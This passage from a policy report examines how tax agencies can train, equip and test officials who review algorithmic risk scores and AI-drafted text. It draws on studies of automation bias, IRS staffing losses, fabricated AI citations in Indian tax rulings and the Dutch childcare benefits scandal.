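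### Hotline workers and judges

Outside tax, researchers have come closer to observing how people respond to a wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse the county should investigate. A tool shows them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the part of the score that predicts a child's removal from the home reaches 18, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

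Some time after the tool went live, the county discovered that the software had recorded some facts about families incorrectly, often as zero, and had therefore shown some wrong scores. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made. Workers followed the tool's recommendation less often when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

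This is good evidence that staff in a real agency can catch errors without anyone warning them. But most of the scores were correct or nearly so, which left few large errors to catch. A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the tool would have shown with the right inputs. Nobody could know whether the tool was right about the child.

The workers had an advantage that many tax officials lack. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records. They could catch an error by noticing that the score did not fit what the caller had described, even if they had no reason to suspect the software.

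In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in which judges could override an algorithm's recommendation. The data come from a US city and start in October 2016, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. When overriding the algorithm, 90 percent of the judges did worse than it would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

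The researchers had to develop statistical methods to estimate part of this result, because a court never finds out how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. Even so, the difference between judges matters in practice. An agency that looked only at the average would forbid overrides, which would prevent other reviewers' mistakes but also lose the best reviewers' corrections. To identify its best reviewers, the agency has to track how individual overrides turn out.

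In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. If tax officials do the same, a mistaken score in the middle of the range will do little damage at review, but an honest taxpayer wrongly given a top score will face an official who takes it seriously.

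### How automation bias and selective adherence arise

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, an auditor might pass a return with obviously false deductions because its risk score was low. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it, as when an official keeps a refund on hold although the taxpayer's documents are in order.

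People miss a machine's errors partly because looking for evidence takes effort, and relying on the machine's output lets them avoid it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier studies of pilots who relied on automated cues instead of actively searching for information. Complex tasks and time pressure can make the problem worse.

Self-protection is another cause, and it can affect even an official who has studied the file carefully. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. The results are consistent with the idea that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake, because the judge can point to it if the defendant commits a crime. A tax official who releases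 a refund against the model's advice cannot defend a mistake in this way.

Selective adherence means following a machine's advice mainly when it fits what one already believes. People look harder for faults in a conclusion that surprises them than in one they expected. An official who thinks restaurants hide cash will find a high risk score for a restaurant plausible and may not check it. If the same model flags a law firm, he may look for an innocent explanation.

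Three survey experiments in the Netherlands tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert, and whether they accept a prediction more readily when it matches a stereotype. Participants judged teachers' performance after receiving a prediction, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence. The first experiment, with 605 participants, found no sign of greater deference to the algorithm. The second, with 904, repeated that result and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

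A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, which is plausible but untested. The experiments also measured automation bias only as extra deference to a machine compared with a human expert. An official who accepts any confident advice, whatever its source, would miss the model's errors but show no automation bias by this measure.

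Tax officials' stereotypes can affect their valuations. In the Dakar photograph test, officials valued the same property 31 percent lower when the researchers described its owner as retired. The officials associated retirement with hardship, though retired owners in Dakar did not have cheaper properties or lower incomes. No algorithm advised the officials in this test, but an official with this belief would probably accept an algorithm's valuation of a pensioner's house more readily if it was low than if it was high.

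Automation bias lowers both the detection rate and the false override rate, because the official rarely overrides the model. Selective adherence worsens both rates. An official who distrusts restaurants and trusts law firms accepts the model's wrong flags against restaurants, which lowers his detection rate, and rejects its correct flags against law firms, which raises his false override rate. He may still reject a fifth of all flags and so appear in the agency's statistics to be judging independently.

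If a manager urges staff to disagree with the model more often, fewer of them will approve its flags mechanically, but they will also have more room to act on prejudice. Making every override hard to justify restrains prejudice but encourages mechanical approval. Managers can't tell a sceptical official from a prejudiced one just by counting overrides, so it helps to compare overrides across types of taxpayer.

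### Experience, training, explanations and accountability

Few studies measure both rates while varying one feature of the reviewer or the job. Most of what researchers know about improving reviewers comes from measuring changes in their accuracy or in how often they agree with a machine.

Experience does not guarantee good judgment, so long service is a poor substitute for testing how well someone reviews. Senegal's inspectors seem to have benefited from experience, but Knebelmann and colleagues conclude that learning on the job would not have improved the Dakar officials' valuations much. Feedback may explain the difference, because an inspector finds out at the end of an audit whether the firm owed more tax, while an official who estimates a property's value may never learn the real one. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that researchers have linked automation bias to people's experience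 and to confidence in their own decisions.

Neither training nor stricter selection of officials looked promising in Dakar. The officials lacked information about prices, which a general course could hardly supply. The result is weaker evidence about training that teaches reviewers where a particular model tends to fail, which the study did not examine.

Explanations can change behaviour without improving judgment. For a random selection of desk audits in Senegal, the researchers gave inspectors either the firm's data in a readable format or the three main risks that the score had flagged. According to the 2022 analysis, this made inspectors more likely to start an audit but did not significantly improve what the audits found. Inspectors may already have seen the same warning signs in the file, and the analysis used partial data. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a similar finding about Facebook's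 news feed, where explanations helped users understand how the system worked but did not help them judge whether its output was correct. An agency that adds reasons to its risk scores should therefore check whether officials now reject more of the wrong ones, because a rise in agreement alone could mean that they are accepting more wrong scores.

*Accountability* has mixed effects. Earlier research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that social accountability, or having to answer to others for one's decisions, reduces automation bias. Elections seem to work differently. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon after the vote, and pretrial misconduct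 changed little throughout.

Voters are likely to punish a judge for releasing someone who then commits a crime, but unlikely to notice someone jailed unnecessarily. Tax officials can face the same imbalance. If a manager asks only about refunds that went to thieves, the safe choice for an official is to keep every flagged refund on hold. Scrutiny is more likely to improve decisions when officials have to answer for delays to honest taxpayers as well as for missed fraud.

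Requiring a supervisor's approval does not guarantee that kind of scrutiny. In Allegheny County, workers departed from wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's consent. In US immigration detention, by contrast, supervisors became more likely to reverse officers' decisions to release someone after June 2017, when the government's risk tool stopped recommending release. Recommendations to detain became much more common, but officers overrode those recommendations only slightly more often than before.

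### Green's case against human oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveys 40 such policies and identifies two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Second, the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing what is wrong with them.

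An agency might, for example, buy a fraud model that performs poorly for self-employed people. When critics object, the agency replies that an official reviews every case. This makes the model acceptable to the public and reduces the pressure to fix it. If the model later harms someone, the agency can blame the official who approved the output. On this view, a weak check is worse than a useless one because it helps keep a bad system in use. The US rules on high-impact AI could allow something similar, because an agency can cite its auditors' independent judgment to justify exempting a model from mandatory testing.

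The best argument for imperfect supervision is that the alternatives can be worse. In Allegheny County, hotline workers kept some faulty scores from being acted on, whereas a fully automated hotline would have acted on all of them. A tenth of the bail judges improved on the algorithm, so good oversight is possible with the right people. Human judgment without an algorithm may also be flawed. In Dakar, officials working without one produced the least accurate and least fair valuations of all. Rejecting an imperfect model there because nobody could supervise it perfectly would have kept that system in place.

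This reply is a convincing defence of human checks, but it does not fully answer the charge of legitimation. A reviewer who catches a third of a model's errors is worth having, but the agency still misleads the public if it presents him as a guarantee against error. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and to submit it to public review, before they adopt an algorithm. That is reasonable for a new system. If a system is already in use, removing the reviewer while the agency gathers evidence could expose taxpayers to errors he now catches, so it makes more sense to keep him and measure his performance.

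### How far the results carry over to tax

The hotline result depends on information that the software did not have. It applies best to an auditor who has the taxpayer's records, or to an employee who has just spoken to someone about a paused refund. It applies poorly to an official who sees only the score and the return the model used to calculate it. He has little reason to disagree except a general feeling about the taxpayer, which leaves him open to selective adherence.

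The bail results need more caution when applied to tax, because a judge has to predict what a defendant will do, and even a perfect reviewer would sometimes be wrong. A tax official usually asks about something that has already happened, such as whether a firm left sales out of its return. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have observed automation bias mostly in diagnostic tasks like this, where a person could find the true answer. Studies of prediction have more often found algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. This suggests that tax officials can become better reviewers than judges if they investigate, but that many will be tempted not to investigate.

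Senegal's inspectors do not fit that pattern neatly, since they avoided the cases the algorithm selected. But they also had their own cases, and opening an audit meant weeks of work. An official who reviews paused refunds gets his cases from the system and can often finish one fastest by agreeing with it. The direction of the bias may therefore depend on which choice takes less work, and an agency can partly predict it from how it designed the job.

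IGC's *Countering customs fraud and corruption with machine learning* describes a randomised trial in Paraguay of an algorithm that predicts import tax evasion. The trial is scheduled to run until September 2026 and should provide more evidence from revenue collection.

All these studies concern scores, recommendations or valuations. A language model's summary is harder to check because it makes many separate claims and may leave something out. If the hotline result holds for text, an official will catch an omission mainly when he already knows something about the case from another source, for instance because he read the taxpayer's letter before the summary.

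## What supervisors need to know and how to test it

The hotline workers in Allegheny County caught wrong scores because they had information about families that the software lacked. Tax officials need a similar advantage over the models they supervise, and it can come from several kinds of knowledge. The law requires training or competence but defines neither, so it gives little guidance on which kinds to choose.

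### Six kinds of knowledge

*Tax law and its exceptions.* An official who knows the exceptions can recognise a claim that is unusual but lawful. Suppose the law lets farmers spread the income of a good year over several years. A model may flag a farmer whose sales doubled while his taxable income barely moved. An official who knows the rule can close the case in minutes, while one who doesn't may disallow the claim. IRS officials told GAO that new laws may change how taxpayers behave, so that models need retraining. Until the models are retrained, an official who has read the new law can take account of changes that they don't reflect.

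Supervisors need to know the group of taxpayers whose cases they review. An official who has audited restaurants for years knows what their records usually look like, how much food they waste and how often new ones lose money. He can dismiss a false alarm about a first-year loss and notice a return that is suspiciously tidy. This knowledge is hard to separate from prejudice. The officials in Dakar who undervalued pensioners' houses also thought they knew the group. A reasonable safeguard is to ask the official which fact in the file supports his belief about this taxpayer.

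A reviewer should know where each figure on his screen came from, how old it is and what a blank means. If an employer corrects a wage report and the model still uses the old one, an honest employee may appear to have hidden income. TIGTA's *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated To Ensure the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024) summarises GAO's 2021 framework for federal agencies that use AI, which advises them to document the origins of the data behind a model and assess their reliability. That documentation helps a reviewer only if someone turns it into a page he can read.

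*Basic statistics.* The base rate is the share of returns in a group that contain an error, before anyone looks at a score. A false alarm is a correct return that the model flags, and a missed error is an incorrect return that it passes. Drift is a change in the data or in a model's performance over time, for instance because taxpayers have changed their behaviour. If auditors confirm 30 percent of flags in spring but only 18 percent in autumn, someone should find out why. The GAO framework advises agencies to decide in advance how much drift they will accept.

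Supervisors need to know the limits of the particular model they oversee, including what the developers built it to find, which taxpayers they tested it on and which facts it never receives. An official who knows that a model was trained on few returns from people with foreign pensions can treat its scores for them with caution. This knowledge does not carry over from one model to the next. Agencies can be unsure even about what kind of system they have. The IRS gave TIGTA a list of 33 AI projects in July 2023, and TIGTA concluded that 16 were not AI. Changing federal guidance explains some of the confusion, but supervisors still need to know which kind of system they have, because they can check a fixed rule by reading it but have to test a model.

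Supervisors need to know administrative law because an agency can be right about the tax and still act unlawfully, for example by ignoring the taxpayer's reply or giving a risk score as the only reason for its decision. An official trained in administrative law should notice these faults before the letter goes out, but a data scientist probably would not.

Nobody needs all six to the same depth. In the allocation below, someone with "basic" knowledge can spot a problem and knows whom to ask, someone with "working" knowledge can apply it without help, and someone with "expert" knowledge can check other people's work.

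| Knowledge | Reviewer | Team manager | Accountable official | Independent assurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax law and exceptions | Working: the rules in his own cases | Expert: settles doubtful cases | Basic: which rules the system touches | Working: compares the model's results with the statute |
| Taxpayer group | Expert: what normal records look like | Working: compares groups across the team | Basic: whom the system affects | Working: tests results by group |
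| Data | Working: source and age of the figures on screen | Basic: recurring faults | Basic: known gaps | Expert: traces data to their source |
| Statistics | Basic: how often a flag is right | Working: the team's error rates | Working: weighs false alarms against missed errors | Expert: designs samples and measures drift |
| Limits of the model | Working: known weak spots | Working: collects and reports new ones | Working: approved uses and conditions | Expert: tests the limits |
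| Administrative law | Working: evidence, reasons and the right to reply | Expert: checks contested decisions | Working: legal authority for the system | Working: checks that safeguards operate |

The level of statistics the accountable official needs is the most debatable entry. The official accepts the risk on the agency's behalf, and he cannot sensibly accept a rate of false alarms that he does not understand. Executives can hire statisticians to do the calculations, and many would rather delegate the subject, but the official still has to judge whether the rate is acceptable.

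An independent assurer will usually be a team, because few people are expert in data and statistics and also know the law. The IRS built its AI Assurance Team from tax professionals, data scientists and lawyers. Its AI policy describes accountable officials as leaders who are "trained and empowered" to assess and accept risk, but does not set out what the training should contain. The policy also lets the leaders of each business unit decide who is accountable for a system's results, so they may choose someone more for their position than for their knowledge.

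### What a flag is worth

Of the skills reviewers need, statistics is the one they are most likely to lack without noticing. Suppose an agency receives 20,000 returns, of which 400 contain an error. Its model flags 1,000 returns, of which 300 contain an error and 700 are false alarms. The model misses the other 100 returns with errors.

The agency could describe this model in several accurate and flattering ways. It finds 75 percent of the errors (300 of 400), wrongly flags fewer than 4 percent of correct returns (700 of 19,600), and classifies 96 percent of all returns correctly (19,200 of 20,000). A reviewer who has heard the last figure in a training session may assume that a flagged return has a 96 percent chance of containing an error. The real chance is 30 percent (300 of 1,000 flags). Correct returns outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a low false alarm rate produces more false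 flags than correct ones.

The mistake also changes how the reviewer interprets the taxpayer's evidence. Suppose 60 percent of people whose flagged returns are correct can send complete receipts, but only 10 percent of those whose returns contain an error can. Among the 1,000 flagged returns, complete receipts will arrive for 420 of the 700 correct returns and 30 of the 300 wrong ones. A taxpayer who sends them has about a 7 percent chance of having made an error, so in most cases the reviewer should accept the return.

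A reviewer who believes the 96 percent figure expects 960 of every 1,000 returns to be wrong and 40 to be correct. He would expect 96 of the wrong returns and 24 of the correct ones to have complete receipts, so he puts the chance of an error in a return with complete receipts at 80 percent. He has read the documents and reasoned correctly from them, but he keeps the case open because he started from the wrong number. His manager could easily miss the mistake, because the work looks careful and the file is full.

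The model's flags are useful even though 70 percent of flagged returns contain no error. Only 2 percent of all returns contain an error, compared with 30 percent of flagged ones, so a flagged return is 15 times as likely as the average one to be wrong. People who know the 30 percent figure may make the opposite mistake and dismiss the flags. A flagged return deserves a look, but the reviewer should not expect to find an error.

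A manager can also use the figure to interpret a reviewer's record. A reviewer who confirms 900 of these 1,000 flags must have wrongly confirmed at least 600. One who rejects 700 has the right total but may have rejected the wrong returns. If he chose them at random, he would on average reject 490 false alarms and 210 real errors, so his detection rate and false override rate would both be 70 percent.

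An average error rate can mislead reviewers too. For example, 400 of the flags might concern a new deduction that the model does not handle well, and only 20 of those returns might contain an error. The rate would then be 5 percent for those flags and 47 percent for the other 600. A reviewer who applies 30 percent to everything will be too hard on the first group and too easy on the second. Agencies should therefore give reviewers the rate for each main type of flag, if they have enough audits to calculate it.

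Everyday language encourages the misreading. The IRS has long used a statistical score called DIF to rate a return's potential for unreported income. Accounting Today's *IRS AI projects fall by the wayside due to staff cuts* quotes Tom O'Saben of the National Association of Tax Professionals, who calls this score "a grade on a tax return" and speaks of returns that fail it. The comparison is misleading because a student who fails an exam got things wrong, while most of the flagged taxpayers in the example did not.

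To find the real error rate among flagged returns, an agency has to audit a random sample of them. Ordinary audit results are a poor substitute because reviewers have already dropped the cases that looked weak to them. The sample also has to be large enough to give a precise estimate. If auditors find 30 errors in 100 sampled returns, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21 to 39 percent.

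Sampling requires staff. In May 2025, an official in the IRS's research unit told GAO that his team could not validate a new AI use because too few people were available to collect the audit information. Without that information, an agency cannot tell its reviewers how often a flag is correct, and statistical training cannot substitute for that figure.

### Checking text that a machine wrote

A single rate of this kind is less useful for generative AI. A draft audit report may contain 50 statements, and a reviewer who knows that 98 percent of such statements are true still has to find the false one.

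PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk* (2026) reports that IRS revenue agents can have generative AI write first drafts of document requests and audit reports, which the agents then review and finalise. A bad document request wastes the taxpayer's time, but he can ask the agent to correct it, whereas a false statement in an audit report may become the basis of a tax bill.

The IRS's AI policy forbids staff to use the output of these systems in government business without "direct human review to confirm the veracity of the information". Employees who break this rule risk discipline, up to removal from federal service. Users are responsible for what they enter into a system and for the output they use. The policy also warns them that models can generate plausible but false information and give different answers to the same question, and that the tool should not replace their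 own judgment.

The rule makes the employee who uses the text responsible for it, in small tasks as well as high-impact ones. Its weakness is that "review" can mean anything from a quick read to a full check of sources. The threat of dismissal gives staff a reason to take care but no method for checking the text. It may also discourage them from admitting that they used AI, although the policy requires them to be transparent about it.

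In *KMG Wires v National Faceless Assessment Centre* (2025), the Bombay High Court set aside a tax assessment that had raised a company's income from about 30 million rupees to almost 280 million. The tax officer had cited three nonexistent court judgments to support one of the additions. The court warned that officials who decide people's rights must verify what AI gives them before relying on it, and it sent the case back for a new notice and a hearing.

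The officer also treated some of the company's purchases as bogus on the ground that the supplier had not answered the department's questions, when the supplier had replied and sent documents. A check of the citations would not have caught this mistake; someone had to compare the draft with the file. The court could set the assessment aside for unfairness as well as for its false authorities, so a supervisor needed to know administrative law to see everything that was wrong with it.

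The other case involved judges. In December 2024 the Bengaluru bench of the Income Tax Appellate Tribunal, which hears appeals against the tax department, ruled for the department in *Buckeye Trust v Principal Commissioner of Income Tax*. Its order relied on judgments that did not exist, and the tribunal withdrew it soon afterwards. Commentators suspected that a chatbot had invented them. Whether or not they were right, the tribunal's members had the seniority and legal training to check the citations, and they still signed the order.

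Banning AI tools may not be enough to prevent false citations. In January 2025 India's finance ministry told its staff to avoid AI tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office devices because of the risk to confidential data. The KMG Wires assessment followed in March. False citations can also reach officers through a taxpayer's submission or a colleague's old draft, so officers need to know how to check citations even if they never use AI themselves.

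A useful check starts with looking up each cited judgment in an official database. The reviewer confirms that the judgment exists, reads enough to see whether it supports the point, and checks that no later court or statute has overturned it. He then traces each fact about the taxpayer to a document in the file. Asking the model whether its citations are real is no substitute for these checks, because its answer can also be false.

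To catch omissions, the reviewer should read the taxpayer's letter before the summary, note its main points and then check that the summary covers them.

Staff have no time for such a check when answers go straight to taxpayers. TIGTA describes an IRS refund chatbot that matches questions to predetermined responses. Staff can approve these responses in advance, but they still have to test whether the chatbot picks the right one. In June 2026 TIGTA recommended that the IRS develop a way to measure the accuracy of its automated chat applications for tax collection (Glover, 2026, *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says*). Chatbot supervisors therefore need to know how to sample and grade conversations, which tax officials do not normally learn.

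### The loss of expertise at the IRS

The IRS has lost many of the people who could supply this knowledge. Its research unit told GAO that between January and May 2025 it lost 63 employees who had supported AI, about a tenth of the unit's staff. Some had worked on AI only part of the time, so the loss in full-time posts was smaller, but most of the 63 were directly involved in designing, developing or overseeing AI projects. The AI governance team, which maintains the agency's list of AI uses and guides project teams through the rules, lost over three-quarters of its employees and contractors.

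Other staff losses affected the same systems. A technology team that supported 11 AI uses lost half its staff, and the agency paused or suspended that support for ten of those uses. Three directors of groups that supported AI across the IRS resigned. The procurement office lost over 40 percent of its staff between May and June 2025, including much of its knowledge of technical contracts. About 80 percent of the agency's AI uses involved contractors in some way, so when an official has a question about a model, the person who knew the contract may have left.

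The IRS later rehired some of the dismissed employees but moved many of them to other work. Officials told GAO that the remaining gaps would be hard to close because of how the dismissals had happened and the requirement to work in an office, and because some experts had found other jobs.

The IRS had not identified the skills it needed to support AI or made a plan to fill the gaps. The personnel official responsible for workforce planning told GAO that the Treasury and the IRS first had to finish their strategic plans. A separate GAO report found that the agency had paused its earlier workforce plans while it developed a new one, in a year when it had seven commissioners by the end of August. Some delay was understandable, but the IRS continued to plan for more AI in the meantime, and it did not need a finished strategy to make a basic list of skills.

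The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to identify the skills it needs and plan for them. Frank Bisignano, its chief executive, acknowledged "significant changes" to staffing and promised to meet or exceed federal standards for AI, according to The Washington Times (2026). GAO listed the recommendation on skills as open and expected a letter from the agency about its progress in the autumn of 2026.

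Since then, Bisignano has promoted an "AI-first IRS". Heckman (2026) reports in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* that the agency hired more than 4,000 people in 2026, but its headcount barely changed after it had cut more than a quarter of its workforce the year before. According to Heckman (2026) in *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities*, TIGTA considers the headcount consistent with historical levels, but found that the cuts happened fast and that many experienced employees left. New recruits can restore the headcount quickly, but they cannot yet have the knowledge of exceptions and taxpayer groups that a reviewer needs to disagree with a model.

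The IRS could respond to GAO's concern by buying AI instead of building it, which reduces the need for developers but does less to reduce the need for people who can test a product on the agency's own taxpayers. The agency still needs these testers because the seller has no access to the audit results and has an interest in a favourable answer. The Treasury's chief information officer told GAO that commercial tools would be more cost-efficient than custom models, and officials in the research unit agreed that some of these tools make sense if the agency has suitable controls. IRS policy directs project teams to obtain vendor documentation that explains what a model does and lets the agency track its performance, but somebody at the agency still has to understand it.

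### Training and certificates

IRS officials told GAO that, with hiring frozen in 2025, they had to rely on training existing staff. The agency's Chief Data and Analytics Officer described several Treasury initiatives on skills such as data literacy, and another official reported growing demand for AI courses. TSCPA's *AI at the IRS* also describes training as the way to counter the loss of specialists. GAO thinks training could close some of the gaps but not all.

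Demand and attendance are weak evidence that a course works. To test whether it improves supervision, an agency could train a random half of its reviewers first, give both halves the same cases with known answers, and compare their detection rates and false override rates. The other half would take the course a few months later. This costs little more than training everyone at once, because the agency has to stagger its courses anyway.

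A general data literacy course will not teach supervisors that a particular model does badly on foreign pensions. The federal rules on high-impact AI call for system-specific training but set no pass mark, so each project team can set its own standard.

A certificate for a named system would make that standard visible. It should expire when the system changes enough to make the old knowledge unreliable. The IRS already requires project teams to update their records when they retrain a model, add a data source, or change a system's purpose or output, and the same events could prompt a short retest for reviewers. The certificate could become another formal sign-off, however, because passing a multiple-choice test shows that an official remembered the training slides but is weak evidence that he will question a confidently worded draft months later.

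### How skill fades

Officials learn what a normal return looks like by working many ordinary cases from start to finish. If software chooses the cases, summarises the documents and proposes the result, they get less of that practice. Experienced officials may become slower to notice an odd return, and recruits may never learn to spot one. The agency may not see the problem for years, because the software keeps producing finished files and the officials keep approving them.

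The best evidence that this happens comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to help doctors find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of the examinations before and 22.4 percent after. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall. Searching a video image also differs from reading accounts. But the doctors were experienced, and the decline appeared within months.

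Research on pilots suggests that some skills fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with parts of the automation switched off. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft by hand, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. If tax work is similar, an official who relies on AI will still know how to fill in an assessment form long after he has become worse at working out what is missing from a file. His manager would probably be slower to notice that decline than trouble with the form.

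Agencies sometimes give up a skill deliberately. The IRS has used AI to read its old computer code and draft a modern version. According to GAO, the agency expected this to reduce the number of staff who need to know the old programming languages. That is reasonable once the old code is gone. Until then, someone who understands both programs has to confirm that they calculate the same tax.

### Rotation, unaided work and planted errors

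An agency can rotate officials between reviewing AI output and doing full audits. Reviewers then regain a feel for complete cases, and auditors learn how the model fails. Rotation also spreads knowledge that would otherwise leave with one person. Productivity falls while people settle in, and rotation can break up the specialised knowledge of a trade that makes a reviewer valuable. Rotation also provides no measure of its benefit, so a manager would have to take that benefit on trust.

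*Unaided casework* keeps the official in his post but hides the AI output for some of his cases. A reviewer with 200 cases a month might work ten of them from the original documents and write down his conclusion before he sees the score or the summary. He keeps his skill, and the agency gets an independent opinion to compare with the model's output. Where the two differ, a senior colleague can look at the file. Showing the reviewer the AI output before the final decision protects the taxpayer from an error that the output would have revealed. The agency should choose the unaided cases at random, because officials would probably pick easy ones.

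Neither method shows directly whether an official catches a wrong output on screen. An agency can test this by planting errors, much as airport security projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reacts. A tax agency could slip made-up cases with known faults into the normal queue. Each fault can test a different kind of knowledge: a flag on a lawful exception, a missing figure recorded as zero, a cited judgment that does not exist, or a summary that leaves out the taxpayer's best document.

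The test needs correct outputs as well as faulty ones, because otherwise an official could score full marks by rejecting everything. With a mix, the agency can measure both the detection rate and the false override rate, and it knows the true answers without having to audit anyone.

Small tests are unreliable for judging individuals. An official who catches seven of ten planted errors may have a true detection rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. If he catches 35 of 50, the range narrows to about 55 to 82 percent. An agency that plants two errors a month in each official's work would need about two years to test one person on 50 errors, but it could collect 50 results from a team of ten in less than three months. Managers should therefore use early results to find which kinds of error the team misses, and wait for more results before ranking its members.

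The frequency of planted errors also affects how people behave. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers missed 7 percent of target objects when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. A test with many planted errors will therefore overstate how well officials catch errors in a system whose text is nearly always right. But frequent planted errors may keep officials alert in their real work. An agency that wants an accurate measurement should plant few errors, while one that wants to train its staff should plant more and tell them afterwards what they missed.

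Planted cases take up time that officials could spend on real taxpayers, and staff may resent them as a trap. Telling officials that the programme exists, but not which cases are planted, should reduce this resentment. The agency also has to make sure that no planted case leads to a letter, a held refund or an entry in a real person's record, which is easier with invented taxpayers than with altered files. If the invented taxpayers look artificial, however, officials will learn to recognise the planted cases without finding the errors in them.

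The three methods work best together, with planted errors used to find weaknesses in supervisors' skills and unaided casework or rotation used to correct them. An agency that can use only one should probably start with unaided casework, because it maintains skill and produces some evidence of it. For text that cites legal authorities, planted errors are the better first choice because a false citation is easy to create and clearly wrong.

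Accountable officials need a different kind of test because they do not review cases. An agency could give them the file of an old system whose faults were discovered later, containing only the test results, complaints and audit outcomes up to the day of approval. They would decide whether to approve it, on what conditions, and which figures they would want to see first. If an official approved the system without asking how many of its flags were wrong, the agency would know to teach that official to check error rates.

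## The information and time a reviewer needs

An official who knows the law, the taxpayers and the model's weaknesses can still approve a wrong output. If he doesn't know why the model flagged a case, he can't tell which fact to check. If he knows the reason but can't see the records behind it, he can't tell whether the fact is right. And if he has only a few minutes, he will probably accept the model's output. In the Netherlands, officials reviewed tens of thousands of benefit applications without knowing why a model had selected them.

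### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study, up to 96 percent for those on low incomes. Parents receive the money in advance, and the benefits agency later reclaims anything they were not entitled to. During the scandal, the agency was part of the tax authority.

From April 2013 to November 2019, the agency ran a risk model every month on new and changed applications for childcare and rent benefits. The junior minister responsible described the model in a letter to parliament (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). Staff built it from examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model compared each application with these examples on indicators such as income, number of children and the distance between home and childcare, and gave it a risk score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 percent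 of applications scored below 0.2. Each month, officials reviewed as many of the highest-scoring applications as staffing allowed.

Officials, not the model, decided who was entitled to benefits, but the selection had consequences before anyone opened the file. New applicants waited between one month and several months for their first payment. Existing recipients kept their old amount but had to wait for any increase they had requested.

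The reviewers did not know an application's score or why it had been selected. The tax authority had already admitted this to the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, 2020). Reviewers checked the application against the legal requirements and, if something seemed wrong, asked the parent for documents.

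Suppose the model had flagged a family because the childcare centre was 12 kilometres from their home. An official who knew this could have phoned the parent, learned that she worked next door to the centre, and closed the case. Without that information, the official would have had to go through the contract, the hours and the payments, and might well have found a missing signature. He would have done his job competently without checking the reason for the flag. The missing signature would also have made the flag look justified, although it was unrelated to the distance.

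According to a second letter from the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022), until the end of 2019 an official could stop a family's childcare benefit and reclaim it merely because some information was missing or the parent had not paid a small part of her own contribution. The agency also wrongly cut benefits when it failed to record documents properly, and it lost some of the evidence parents sent.

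Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that many families then had to repay tens of thousands of euros at once. Reviewers could label a parent a fraudster for any error, however minor. If a parent with that label owed more than €3,000, the tax authority assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent lost the right to pay in instalments. Some families lost their homes, and some parents lost their jobs, fell ill or divorced. Parents who asked what was wrong with their applications often got no answer.

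The data protection authority found that the agency's use of nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. One indicator recorded whether the applicant was Dutch. Not being Dutch raised the score, though never by enough to trigger a review on its own. The agency removed this indicator from the childcare model in October 2018, but another indicator, how long someone had held a Dutch citizen number, was also linked to nationality. The authority fined the finance minister in 2021.

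Amnesty International described the use of nationality as racial profiling. It also objected that reviewers could not see what a score was based on, and that nobody had assessed the risks to human rights before the agency started using the model. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the victims of the childcare benefits policy had suffered an unprecedented injustice. The government resigned the following month.

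### The model, the law and official policy

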